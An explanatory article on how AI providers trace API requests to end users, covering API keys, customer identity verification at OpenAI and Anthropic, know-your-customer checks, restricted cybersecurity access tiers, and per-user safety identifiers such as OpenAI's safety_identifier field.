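# Attributing API traffic to end users through verification and user identifiers

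## Who sits between an AI provider and the person using an application

Attributing API traffic to end users means working out which person is behind a request that reached an AI model through someone else's software. Providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the companies that run the models. Some people use a provider's model directly, through its own chat product. Others reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Developers are the companies or individuals who pay for API access, build an application on the provider's model, and offer it to their own users. Those end users usually have no account with the provider, and some do not know whose model is answering.

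This causes trouble when an end user does something the provider forbids. The provider may notice the request and can tell which customer to bill for it, but it doesn't know who typed it. To help trace requests to end users, a provider can verify who its customers are, and a developer can attach a code to each request that represents the user who made it. The usefulness of either measure depends on which party holds which information.

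*Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) described this arrangement before today's chatbots, when the products on sale were mostly face recognition, translation and speech services. Customers signed up online in a few clicks and connected the model to their own systems. One customer might use an object-recognition service to run a warehouse while another used the same service for video surveillance, and the provider had little contact with either.

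### One question from one student

Suppose a small company runs a tutoring application for school students, with 50,000 users. The company has one account with a provider, which makes it a customer organization, the account holder that the provider bills and can suspend. The application sends every user's questions under a single API key, a secret string that identifies the customer organization to charge. One evening a student asks why a reaction in her chemistry homework gives off heat.

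Her question goes first to the developer's server. The developer largely chooses how much to learn about her. If the application requires registration, the developer has whatever name and email address she entered. If she pays by card, the account is also linked to that card. The server receives her text and the network address (IP address) she connects from, which it needs to send the reply. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a page of advice for developers, recommends that users register and log in. It says that linking to an existing account, such as Gmail, may help, and that asking for a credit card or an identity card reduces risk further.

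OpenAI only advises this, though, and concedes that linked accounts will not suit every product. A tutoring application that lets visitors try it without an account may hold little more than a network address and a record of one visit. Some services deliberately ask for less. In *Untangling Attribution*, a paper on tracing cyberattacks, Clark and Landau mention sites about illness and medical options whose owners carefully avoid collecting identifying information because they think anonymous visitors will ask franker questions.

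The developer's server then sends the provider a new request. It copies in the student's question, probably adds some instructions about how a tutor should answer, and attaches the API key. OpenAI's *API Overview* warns developers never to expose the key in a browser or an app. This security rule has a large effect on attribution because it means the student's phone normally never contacts the provider. The provider receives the IP address of the developer's server, while the student's own address goes only to the developer. An exception is live voice sessions, for which OpenAI lets a developer's server create a short-lived secret tied to one session. A device that connected directly with such a secret would show its own address.

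Some developers use a gateway, such as OpenRouter, which passes requests from many developers to several providers. The developer calls OpenRouter with a key it issued and pays for the traffic from a balance held there. The gateway receives the text of the question and can identify the developer's account, but it receives nothing else about the student unless the developer sends it. If the gateway pays the provider from its own account, the provider's billing records list the gateway as the customer and identify neither the tutoring company nor the student. A cloud company that resells a model can also sit between the developer and the provider. How much a gateway or reseller tells the provider about its developers depends on their contract and on how the service was built.

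Javadi and colleagues list the data that a provider, at the end of the chain, can draw on when it receives a request: the time, the client's network address (here, that of the developer's server), the size of the input, the account credentials, the input itself and the model's output. OpenAI attributes usage to an organization and to a project within it, and gives each request a unique ID. A developer can add its own ID, which OpenAI logs for many kinds of request. But OpenAI asks developers to use a different value for every request, so the ID can't be used to tell whether two requests came from the same student.

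Providers charge by use, so they must already keep some record of transactions, and Javadi and colleagues suggested building misuse monitoring on those records. The warning signs they proposed include a sudden rise in a customer's face-recognition traffic and a pattern of use unlike that of other customers. Because these signs only describe customers, a provider could learn that something odd was happening at the tutoring company and still not know which of its users was responsible. They found the same problem under European data protection law. Monitoring that touched sensitive personal data would probably need the explicit consent of the people concerned, and a provider could hardly find out whom to ask without processing the data first.

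The text of the request is the exception, because it normally reaches the provider more or less as the student wrote it. If she pastes in an essay with her name and school at the top, the provider receives her name by accident. But it can't tell from this alone that the name belongs to the person typing, since she could be asking for comments on a classmate's essay.

### What the key shows

Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys* states the rule in a heading: "API keys are for projects, authentication is for users". A project here is the application or site that makes the call. The key lets the recipient recognise that application, count its calls, filter the logs for it and refuse it service, but it does not identify the person using the application. Google Cloud's *API Keys Overview* recommends keys for reading public data anonymously, and also describes using them to assign requests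 to a project for quotas and billing. The two uses are compatible because a provider can bill an account without knowing who the people behind it are.

Even the link from key to customer is reliable only if the customer keeps the key secure. Google Cloud warns that keys are often easy to steal and that a stolen one keeps working until the project's owner revokes or regenerates it. Keys that OpenRouter creates during sign-up, by contrast, expire after 180 days and have a $100 credit limit. At OpenAI, revoking a key takes effect within seconds, but somebody has to notice the problem first. Until a stolen key stops working, the thief's traffic looks like the tutoring company's, and the company is billed for it.

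If the student had logged in to ChatGPT and asked the same question there, the provider would have known far more about them. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists what the company collects from account holders: name, contact details, date of birth, payment information, IP address, device and browser details, approximate location, and prompts. The policy excludes content that OpenAI processes on behalf of API customers, which is covered by its agreements with them. A question the student sends through an API customer's application is therefore attached to that company rather than to a personal account.

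| Information | Developer | Gateway, if there is one | Provider, through the API | Provider, if she logs in to its own chat product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's name and email | If the application asks for them | Only if the developer sends them or they appear in the text | Only if someone passes them on or they appear in the text | Yes, as she entered them |
| Student's payment details | If she pays the developer | No | No | If she pays the provider |
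| Student's network address | Yes | Normally the developer's server address instead | Normally the address of the developer's or gateway's server instead | Yes |
| Text of the question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who pays for the model | Its own account | The developer's account | The developer's account, or only the gateway's | The student's account, if it is a paid one |

A personal account does not prove who the user is. She may have given a false name or be using her mother's login. But the provider can still see that the same account asked one question today and another last week, and can suspend that account without affecting anyone else's.

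### Four claims that sound alike

People who talk about "knowing the user" often conflate four claims: that a key is valid (authentication), that a customer is who it says it is (verification), that several requests come from the same user (identification by code), and that a particular person did a particular thing (attribution). NIST, the US standards agency, carefully defines much of this vocabulary, and its definitions fit well enough by analogy. They don't apply directly because NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) do not explicitly address access to APIs on a person's behalf, and they are about identifying human beings, whereas a provider's customer is often a company.

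NIST's *Glossary* defines authentication as the process of proving control of an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic key, that belongs to an account. The tutoring company's server authenticates when it presents its API key and the provider finds the key on its list of live ones. A thief with a copy of the key could authenticate too. Authentication also doesn't establish that the tutoring company exists. Somebody could have opened the account under an invented business name with a working card, and every request since then would still authenticate.

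Verification deals with the invented business. NIST defines it as confirming that an applicant holds the identity they claim. It is part of identity proofing, which also includes collecting evidence and checking that it is genuine and belongs to the applicant. For a customer organization, the evidence is an identity document or business records. The guidelines grade identity proofing and authentication on separate three-level scales, and NIST has organizations choose a level for both because a high level in one does not ensure a high level in the other. Suppose the provider has checked the tutoring company's registration papers and is satisfied. It now knows whom to contact, but if two alarming requests arrive an hour apart, it cannot tell whether one student sent both or two students sent one each, because both requests came from the same server under the same key.

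A developer can assign a code to each user's account and send it with every request, so the provider can sort the traffic by user without learning anyone's name. NIST calls such a code a pseudonymous identifier, "meaningless but unique", which lets the recipient link several interactions to one person. OpenAI recommends these codes for products in which individuals use a model, but does not require them. The developer can use its own records to match a code to an account and whatever name is on it.

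The code, however, is tied to the account. If the student's brother borrows her laptop and asks the tutor something he shouldn't, or she shares her password with half the class, their questions carry her code too. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, in the authentication volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), claim only that a successful login gives reasonable assurance that today's visitor is the same one as before. They add that even the stronger grades of authentication protect against theft of a password or key and are not designed to stop an owner from willingly giving it away, which very few technical controls can detect or prevent. The code therefore links requests to one another more reliably than it links them to a particular person.

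Attribution is the claim that a particular person or organization carried out an action, and it needs a stated degree of confidence. Clark and Landau found that, for attacks on the Internet, attribution can mean identifying a machine's owner, its physical location or the individual responsible. For the tutoring request, the machine that contacted the provider belongs to the tutoring company or to a hosting firm that rents it out, and it may be in a data centre in another country. The individual is the student or her brother. Clark and Landau think network addresses are a more useful starting point than people often assume. The address is a starting point here too, but it leads only to the developer.

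These forms of identification don't depend on one another. An unverified company can still send good user identifiers. Questions that a student signs with her full name might be easier to attribute than questions sent with an identifier, if the developer's records confirm the name.

How much attribution someone needs depends on what they want to do with it. Clark and Landau describe a flood attack, in which thousands of hijacked computers overwhelm a website. To stop the flood, the defenders need the addresses of the attacking machines quickly. It hardly matters if they block an innocent machine for a few minutes. To bring the attacker to justice, they need to identify a person, which can take longer. A provider that only wants to stop the bad requests can shut off the tutoring company's key, which also cuts off the other 49,999 users, or ask the developer to block one user's code. To name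 the person who typed the requests, the provider needs the developer's records and some reason to believe that the account holder was at the keyboard.

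## How providers check who their customers are

A provider can ask for proof of who runs the tutoring company before answering any of the company's requests. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking some API customers for such proof and gave Verified Organization status to those who passed.

Singh (2025), in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, reported the original terms. Someone at the organization had to present a government-issued ID from one of more than 200 accepted countries, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. OpenAI warned that some organizations would not be eligible and suggested that they check again later. Because the ID belonged to a person rather than the organization, passing mainly showed that someone identifiable had vouched for the account.

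OpenAI said it introduced verification because a small minority of developers were breaking its usage policies. It said the checks would reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to everyone else. Singh raised a second possible motive. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had taken large amounts of data through the API in late 2024, perhaps to train models of its own. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the research firm Forrester guessed that the scheme would help OpenAI keep out malicious developers, enforce rate limits, hold each developer to a single organization, and connect real identities with prompts that slip past a model's safeguards.

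I'd be cautious about that last one.

If a student gets a dangerous answer from a tutoring application built on OpenAI's API, the identity OpenAI has on file is that of the person at the tutoring company who showed a passport.

### What unverified customers went without

OpenAI let unverified customers keep using its existing models, but restricted their access to the newest ones or some of their features. It sorts API customers into five usage tiers, largely by how much they have paid. In April 2025, a developer listed the restrictions on two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Unverified customers in tiers 1 to 3 could use neither model. Those in tiers 4 and 5 could use both but received no reasoning summaries, which are short accounts of the steps a model takes before it answers. No unverified customer could stream o3's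 answers, meaning receive them piece by piece as the model wrote them.

Another developer copied OpenAI's help text into *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?* It matches the list on streaming and adds that verification also opened reasoning summaries for the older o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI noted there that some organizations might already have these features without verifying. The image model gpt-image-1 had a firmer rule. A tier 5 customer who tried it got an error message asking for verification, which he posted in *Gpt-images-1 403;What are the conditions for requesting this model gpt-image-1?*

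When GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini came out, unverified customers could use both models but not stream their output. *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but not stream them?*, a thread started by a developer, argued that this made no sense and that a model should be either fully open or fully closed to unverified customers.

The restrictions make more sense if OpenAI had more than one worry. A reasoning summary adds little danger to an answer the customer can get anyway, but it would help someone train a rival model on OpenAI's output. Withholding summaries therefore fits the DeepSeek suspicion better than a fear of harmful answers. OpenAI may have restricted streaming for a different reason, because a customer who streams starts reading before any check on the whole answer can finish. *Cybersecurity checks*, a later OpenAI guide for API customers, warns that an error may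 arrive partway through a streamed answer if OpenAI's systems find the request suspicious. Both explanations are guesses based on the pattern of restrictions.

### Business records and identity documents

OpenAI now runs two checks, and a product may require either or both. OpenAI's current help page, *API Organization Verification*, describes each check.

To verify a business, OpenAI asks for its legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address and contact details, and an accurate description of its activities or intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official business documents, and evidence that the person filling in the form is authorized to do so. It may check the answers against government registers and screen the customer for compliance or other risks.

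OpenAI's identity verification requires an original, physical government document with a name, date of birth and portrait, and a device that can photograph it. OpenAI may also ask for a selfie. It accepts passports, driver's licences and residence permits, but not scans, screenshots or digital licences on phones.

A person with a genuine passport can open an account for a company that doesn't exist. Didit's *Business Verification for AI API Access* makes this point and says that a provider checking an organization needs to know whether the company is real and who runs it. Didit sells identity checks, so it profits when providers agree, but the tutoring company's case supports the argument. The company's registration number proves that a company of that name exists. Because the number is probably public, it can't show that the applicant works there. This is presumably why OpenAI reserves the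 right to ask for evidence of authority.

The limit on each document has changed too. In June 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 still reported, in *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, that a document could verify one organization every 90 days. OpenAI now says that an individual can verify only one account or organization and that multiple attempts may lead to blocked access. Read literally, this rule is much stricter, because OpenAI gives no waiting period after which the same person may verify another.

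Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar requirements. The main difference is that Anthropic requires someone verifying for an organization to have both the company's details and a personal identity document ready, whereas OpenAI may ask for business records alone.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When it asks | Before access to certain products, features, models or programs | For "a few use cases", including certain capabilities and routine integrity checks |
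| Company details | Legal name, address, activities or intended use; registration or tax number and documents if requested | Legal name, address and registration number |
| Personal document | Physical government ID, where the product requires identity verification | Physical government ID |
| Selfie | If requested | If requested |
| After a failure | Another attempt or an appeal only where the process offers one; no manual override | Several attempts, then a help form |

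Customers who buy a model through a cloud company may also have to pass the original provider's checks. In April 2025, a user of Microsoft's Azure service received an error about an unverified organization when he tried to stream o3, and asked whether he was supposed to verify through OpenAI (Kannan, 2025, *Need help with azure openai organization verification for o3 streaming*). Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models, but OpenAI states in *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* that customers who get them there still need its approval. An error message and a special program are limited evidence of what Microsoft or Amazon asks of an ordinary API customer.

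### Know-your-customer checks

Banks call this sort of work know-your-customer, or KYC. A bank identifies the customer, assesses how risky the customer is, and keeps monitoring what the customer does. When a jeweller opens an account, for instance, the bank checks the owner's identity and the company's papers, takes into account that jewellers handle a lot of cash, and then looks out for deposits that don't fit the business. Some of the monitoring follows fixed rules. American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, according to *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato opposes broad KYC duties for AI and doubts, among other premises, that timely enforcement requires knowing more about customers.

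Organization verification is the first part of attributing API traffic to end users. According to Didit, a know-your-customer (KYC) program starts with identity verification, and later steps, such as screening against sanctions lists and monitoring for suspicious activity, build on it.

It also supplies some of the second part. OpenAI's current business check includes risk screening and a question about intended use, and in 2025 OpenAI already considered more than identity. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, another thread on its forum, an OpenAI support representative said customers could get access to o3 and o4-mini either by verifying or by belonging to a "trust group". These groups typically consisted of tier 4 and 5 customers with mature accounts and good billing records. The representative also said an organization with a valid identity document could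 still fail verification because of an "integrity flag".

A customer could therefore pass without showing a document, or fail despite showing a genuine passport. The representative who described the process admitted to still catching up on it, and the details may be slightly wrong. But if the description is broadly right, "verified" meant that OpenAI had confirmed the customer's identity and was also satisfied with their account. Customers who failed couldn't tell which check they had failed.

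Verification doesn't supply the third part. OpenAI checks the tutoring company once, and its instructions give no date for another check. The company could change owners a month later. OpenAI monitors traffic separately and may suspend access to its cybersecurity models when it detects suspicious activity, even for customers it has already approved.

### The developer's checks on its own users

OpenAI passes part of the KYC work to developers. It advises them, under the heading "Know your customer", on using log-ins, linked accounts, payment cards and identity cards to check their users. If the tutoring company follows this advice, OpenAI might hold the company's registration details and a manager's identity check, while the company holds the student's email address.

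OpenAI can deny access to a model to a developer who won't complete verification, but it only recommends that developers check their own users. A verified company can therefore launch an application without asking visitors to identify themselves.

NIST's identity assurance levels give a rough way to compare the checks. At the lowest level, applicants may supply their own details, but the service must validate the important ones against a credible source and take steps to link them to the applicant. The middle level requires more evidence and stricter tests of whether it is genuine and belongs to the applicant. The highest level requires a trained staff member to meet the applicant in person and collect a biometric, such as a facial image.

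An ordinary log-in falls below even the lowest level. The student can type any name, and a confirmation email shows only that she can open the mailbox. If she signs in through a Gmail account, the tutoring company learns that she controls that account, but Google may not know her real name. A payment card is better evidence because a bank has probably identified the cardholder. But the card may be her mother's, and the company may learn little more than that the payment went through.

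A developer learns much more by testing an identity document and comparing it with the applicant's face than by glancing at an uploaded photo of it. The document and selfie checks at OpenAI and Anthropic look closest to NIST's middle level. Neither company claims to meet that level, and a single driver's licence might not satisfy its rules on evidence. Neither company describes meeting applicants in person, so the checks as described do not meet the highest level.

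A stronger check isn't always sensible for a developer. Many of the tutoring company's users are too young to have a payment card or a driver's licence, so requiring one for help with chemistry homework would shut them out. The case for requiring one is stronger when the model behind the application could do more harm if misused.

### Anthropic's checks on Claude users

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users of its chatbot, Claude, for government identification (Business Today, *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude*, 2026). It then revised its privacy policy, effective 8 July, to cover collecting an identity document, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry.

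Anthropic has described the scope in two ways. Its spokesperson Michael Aciman said the change applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). On its help page, Anthropic describes a broader scope, saying that it may ask users for identification when they try certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. Aciman may have been describing how Anthropic was using the policy at the time, while the help page allows for wider use.

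Persona, an outside company, collects the documents and selfies and keeps them on its own systems. Anthropic sets the rules for their use and can view them, for example to review an appeal. It says it doesn't train models on them. Anthropic can still ban an account that passes the check. Business Today lists grounds that include repeated policy violations, creating an account from an unsupported location and being under 18.

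None of this appears to apply to people who use other companies' applications. The revised policy covers Anthropic's consumer plans, Free, Pro and Max, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) likewise describes checks on certain consumer uses. If the tutoring application ran on Claude, the student would have no Claude account where the request could appear, and Anthropic describes no procedure for asking a developer's users to identify themselves. It could ask the tutoring company to verify as a business. The student might therefore have to show a passport to use Claude directly, but give only an email address, or nothing, to use it through the tutoring application.

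According to Didit, Anthropic also promised "strengthened verification for educational and startup accounts" in its February 2026 report on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Didit points out that such accounts often come with free credits and generous limits but have traditionally faced the lightest checks.

### Access tied to a person, an organization and a project

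OpenAI scrutinizes customers much more closely when they want help with cybersecurity. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's owner repair it or help an intruder exploit it, and the two may word their requests in much the same way, so OpenAI takes into account who is asking.

OpenAI launched a program called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to do more to show that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August, McCann (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* on a simpler two-tier arrangement under the product name Daybreak. OpenAI intends Daybreak Blue for everyday defensive work, such as analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red covers advanced security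 testing and vulnerability research, and gives access to specialised models that other customers can't use.

The difference between tiers can be very large. On a set of cybersecurity requests described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary customers and 2.0% for those with Blue access. OpenAI tested its own models, and the gap would presumably be smaller on easier requests. Still, mistakenly approving a customer for Red could matter a great deal.

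A company that wants access goes through several steps, which OpenAI sets out for its enterprise customers:

1. The company submits an intake form, and one of its administrators must approve the application.
2. Persona emails the contact on the form and carries out a "Know Your Business" check.
3. OpenAI makes its own review of eligibility and suitability.
4. OpenAI confirms which tier, models, users and organization it has approved.
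5. An owner of the API organization switches Daybreak on for a particular project, which can't be the default one.

OpenAI says that Blue approval applies only to the authorized person or service, organization, project, model, and the product in which they use it. A key from another project at the same company won't work. For GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted cyber model, OpenAI by default also requires the company to list the network addresses that requests may come from, so a thief who copied the key would still need to send requests from one of those addresses.

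Individuals can apply for Blue but, apart from a few exceptions, not for Red. OpenAI requires them to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device that proves its owner is present at log-in. This combines identity proofing and authentication, which NIST grades separately. Someone who turns off the required account security loses approval and has to verify their identity again.

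OpenAI deals with the problem of unknown end users in Daybreak by forbidding approved customers to enable it for "customer-facing applications, downstream product traffic, or third-party access". A bank's security team may use it on the bank's own systems, but a software company may not build it into a product for sale. OpenAI refers companies that want to do so to a separate partner program. It similarly offers GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology research model, to approved organizations for internal research by authorized users.

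The rule narrows down who could have sent a request, but if ten engineers share the approved project's key, OpenAI can't tell from the key which of them sent it. The vetting can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification of individual Blue users, withdrew access from the affected accounts, and asked those users to reapply. It apologised and said the error was its own.

### Three difficult customers

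The standard check gives odd results for some ordinary businesses. Suppose the tutoring company grows to 501 employees, and its operations manager verifies it with her passport. OpenAI has confirmed her identity, but the other 500 employees can work under the company's verified status without being checked. If an employee misuses the model, the passport identifies the manager, who almost certainly didn't do it but may know where to find the internal logs. If she resigns, the company still needs someone who can answer OpenAI's questions. Forrester advised firms to set up a formal process for granting staff access to models and removing it when they leave. That would help, but the records would stay with the company.

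A consultant who builds applications for a dozen clients could have vouched for about four of those organizations a year under the original rule, but can vouch for only one in total under the current rule. In *Unable to reset the verification link*, a forum user complained that the 90-day limit didn't account for consultants who develop API products for others.

The consultancy could ask each client to open its own account and have one of its own staff complete the verification. This gives OpenAI the clearest record, since each client is then responsible for its own traffic, but it is inconvenient for small clients who hired a consultant to avoid such work. The consultancy could instead run all twelve applications from its own account, if OpenAI's terms and the contracts allow it. OpenAI would then know who the consultancy is, but there would be another company between OpenAI and the end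 users, and a suspension could stop all twelve applications at once. The limit of one organization per person is a reason to use separate accounts. Forrester had expected this and thought it would help OpenAI vet organizations.

The third customer is a legitimate developer who fails the check. OpenAI lets her keep whatever access she already has, but it won't manually override the result or give more details about the decision, so she may not learn what to correct. This seems stricter than in 2025, when the support representative in *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken* wrote that OpenAI could make manual exceptions in rare cases.

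### Failed checks and face scans

Developers have reported verification failures in several forum threads. In *Organization could not be verified*, one said he had tried a passport, a driver's licence and a national identity card without success, then heard nothing from support. Others in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* said the link expired after a first failed attempt and the button for a new link produced the old one. One developer got stuck this way because of a blurry licence photo. Persona referred people back to OpenAI, whose support chat left some waiting for days.

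In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, OpenAI's representative later attributed most of the recent failures to two causes. Either someone had already used the same document for another organization, or a recently upgraded account had got stuck in an outdated state. One developer replied that neither applied to him. He had submitted his company's articles of incorporation and several identity documents, and he suspected the system was rejecting him because his face had aged in 12 years. The representative looked up his organization and told him OpenAI had since approved it.

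These threads show that failing the check is poor evidence of dishonesty, since a blurry photo, an expired link or a document used for a second business can each cause a failure. They can't be used to estimate how often the check fails, because people who pass in five minutes rarely write about it.

A refusal in the cybersecurity program could be even harder to interpret. A security researcher wrote in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that Persona had accepted his identity but OpenAI still turned him down. He said Anthropic's comparable program had approved him at once. OpenAI told him that his identity could not be verified "or your account is ineligible at this time". He took this for a bug, and it may have been one, but OpenAI may instead have accepted his identity and declined him for another reason. A provider has some reason to be vague, since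 a detailed explanation would also help dishonest applicants, but vagueness leaves honest applicants unsure why they were refused.

Some developers object to the check even when it works. In *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but not stream them?*, one refused to let an outside company photograph him, and another complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned biometric data before taking payment. *OpenAI Non-Announcement* raises concerns about what would happen to the scans if Persona went bankrupt or was breached.

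A post in the same thread argued that the scheme broke an Oregon law on scanning driver's licences. The text it quotes restricts machine reading of the data encoded on a licence, but allows a business to do this when checking that the licence is authentic or verifying the identity of a customer who doesn't pay in cash. Even then, the business may not store or share the information. A court would have to decide whether photographing a licence for Persona counts as machine reading.

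OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* briefly cites compliance and security, says that OpenAI sometimes needs more information to confirm that users are eligible, and rules out exceptions. It doesn't discuss the face scan, which connects the identity document to the person presenting it. Without the scan, anyone holding the manager's passport could vouch for the tutoring company. But facial data is also what developers least want to hand over, and they can't replace their faces if somebody steals it.

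For a small developer, the risk of losing access may matter more than the photograph. A developer building a start-up alone wrote in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* that an unexplained ban could leave his customers without service at any time, and that he had no personal contact at OpenAI. He planned to have alternatives to OpenAI ready, even if that took extra time.

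## The identifiers developers send for each user

Verification gives the provider a contact at the tutoring company, but the 50,000 students still share one API key. To tell them apart, the provider relies on an end-user identifier, a code that the company can attach to each request.

### A field in the request

A request to a model is a short piece of text with labelled fields. Slightly simplified, and with notes on the right, the student's chemistry question might leave the company's server like this:

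```
API key:            (the company's secret)       who pays
model:              gpt-6.1-terra                which model should answer
input:              Why does this reaction       what the student asked
                    give off heat?
safety_identifier:  c41f09e7b2...                which student asked
```

OpenAI can test the key, but it has no list of the company's students to check the last line against. If the company left that line out, OpenAI would still accept the request.

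The code above is the start of a hash, a scrambled form of the student's account name, so it means little to anyone without the company's records. The company sends the same code when she returns on Thursday with a question about acids.

### Why OpenAI replaced the "user" field

OpenAI's older field for this purpose was called `user`. By 2025 it also had a second purpose, related to the price of requests.

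Suppose every request from the tutoring company begins with the same 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions on how a tutor should behave. A machine that has just processed those instructions can reuse the work for the next student, and OpenAI charges less for the reused tokens. This reuse, called prompt caching, works only if the next request reaches a machine that still has the earlier work stored.

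OpenAI explained how it chose a machine for each request in *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, a thread on its developer forum. It grouped requests by organization and by a hash of roughly the first 256 tokens, so prompts with the same opening went to the same machine. Above about 15 requests a minute, traffic spilled over to more machines. The `user` value also affected the grouping, and OpenAI suggested setting it to increase cache reuse for prompts with long shared openings.

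A developer in the thread pointed out that if the tutoring company sent a different `user` value for each student, OpenAI might spread their requests across machines that hadn't yet processed the shared instructions. The company would then lose the discount it had designed its prompts to get. He added that a separate value for each user can help in a busy application with long conversations, because a student's next message is then more likely to reach the machine that holds her conversation so far.

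The cheapest value for the identifier depended on the application's traffic, and for some applications it was one constant for all users. Abuse tracking, however, always needs a separate value for each user. A company that used a constant to save money would have unintentionally identified 50,000 students to OpenAI as one person.

OpenAI split the `user` field in two in 2025. Developers now put the routing hint in `prompt_cache_key` and the code for the user in `safety_identifier`. The tutoring company can use one `prompt_cache_key` for all its students and give each student a different `safety_identifier`. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* confirms that `safety_identifier` replaces `user` for detecting abuse.

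In *User body parameter not read when connecting to the chat completions API*, a forum member wrote that the old field had existed for more than three years and that he doubted anybody had ever heard from OpenAI about a user code. That is one person's impression, and OpenAI could have used the codes internally without telling anyone. The new field has a stated benefit for the developer. For its cybersecurity models, OpenAI says it may suspend a single user if the developer sends codes, and the whole organization if the developer doesn't.

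OpenAI took a while to replace `user` with `safety_identifier` in every product. In June 2026, its *Safety checks* still listed the new field only for the two main text interfaces, Responses and Chat Completions. *Build with child safety in mind* told developers to put the same identifier in `user` when they generated or edited images. OpenAI has since extended `safety_identifier` to images and deprecated `user` there.

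### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI lets developers send a safety identifier, a stable code for each user, but doesn't require it. Developers who use these identifiers should include one with every request and create it by hashing the user's email address or internal user number. For image requests, the identifier can have at most 128 characters.

Visitors who try the product without logging in have no account to base an identifier on, so OpenAI lets the developer send a session ID instead. Because a session ID covers only one visit, a student who uses the free preview on Monday and again on Tuesday will probably look like two people.

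In the Realtime API, OpenAI's interface for live spoken conversation, the code instead goes in a header (a labelled line sent ahead of the main request) named `OpenAI-Safety-Identifier`. If a student's phone will connect directly to OpenAI, the company's server includes the header when it requests the session's short-lived secret. OpenAI then binds the code to the session, so the phone, which the student controls, never has to supply it.

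Codes don't carry over between interfaces or sessions. Suppose the student types a question, asks for a diagram and then switches to voice. The company has to send her code with the text request, with the image request and again when it sets up the voice session. If its programmers leave the code out of the image request, OpenAI receives that request with no user attached, even though the text request included her code.

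### What other providers accept

Anthropic's field is the optional `metadata.user_id`. According to *Class*, the field's reference entry in Anthropic's Ruby library, developers may fill it with a hash, a randomly generated ID or another opaque string, but should leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers. In the entry, Anthropic says it may use the ID to help detect abuse but does not promise to suspend one user rather than the whole customer.

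Google handles the code as a label, which is a name and value that a customer attaches to a request. Customers mostly use labels to divide their bills by team or project. Google Cloud's *Custom metadata labels* also describes a label called `safety_identifier` for requests to its Gemini models and its video generator, Veo. Developers set this label to an anonymized code for each user so that Google can direct feedback about policy violations at a specific user rather than the whole project.

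Google's general rules for labels are poorly suited to this purpose. A value can have at most 63 characters, but a SHA-256 hash, a very common kind, is usually written with 64. Each label name can have up to 1,000 different values over the life of a billing account, and Google may drop the label without notice if a customer exceeds that limit. The tutoring company would reach it after labeling 1,000 of its 50,000 students. Google may well exempt the safety label, which has separate formatting rules, but the general rules include no exception. Under those rules, Google also silently ignores request labels from customers who have paid for reserved capacity.

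Microsoft's Azure service has a set of optional fields called `UserSecurityContext`, which are mainly for the customer's benefit. Microsoft recommends sending at least `EndUserId` (the number that its log-in system, Entra ID, assigns to a user) and `SourceIP` (the address the user connects from). Both then appear in security alerts from Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's monitoring product, and the customer's analysts can use them to block a user or link several alerts.

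A developer who sends `SourceIP` passes on the student's network address, which normally stops at the developer's server. Microsoft asks developers to keep sensitive personal information out of `EndUserId`, but a worked example on an independent blog, *Defender for AI and User Context*, puts an email address in the field. Microsoft also warns that a request succeeds even if the developer misspells a field's name, so a company could believe for months that it was sending user codes when it wasn't.

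Meta's support for `safety_identifier` is less certain. Meta's *Chat completion* says that its API accepts requests written for OpenAI's, but doesn't list `safety_identifier` in its short table of parameters or among the OpenAI parameters that Meta rejects. The clearest statement is in *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the documentation for a gateway run by the web-hosting company Vercel. It includes Meta among the providers that receive a `safety_identifier`, but what Meta does with it is unclear.

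| Provider | Field | What the developer should send | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `safety_identifier`, or a header for live voice | Hashed username, email or user number; session ID for visitors who haven't logged in | Detecting abuse and acting against one user |
| Anthropic | `metadata.user_id` | Random ID, hash or other opaque code | May help detect abuse |
| Google | `safety_identifier` label | Anonymized code for each user | Directing policy feedback at one user |
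| Microsoft Azure | `EndUserId` and `SourceIP` in `UserSecurityContext` | Entra ID number and network address | Security alerts for the customer |
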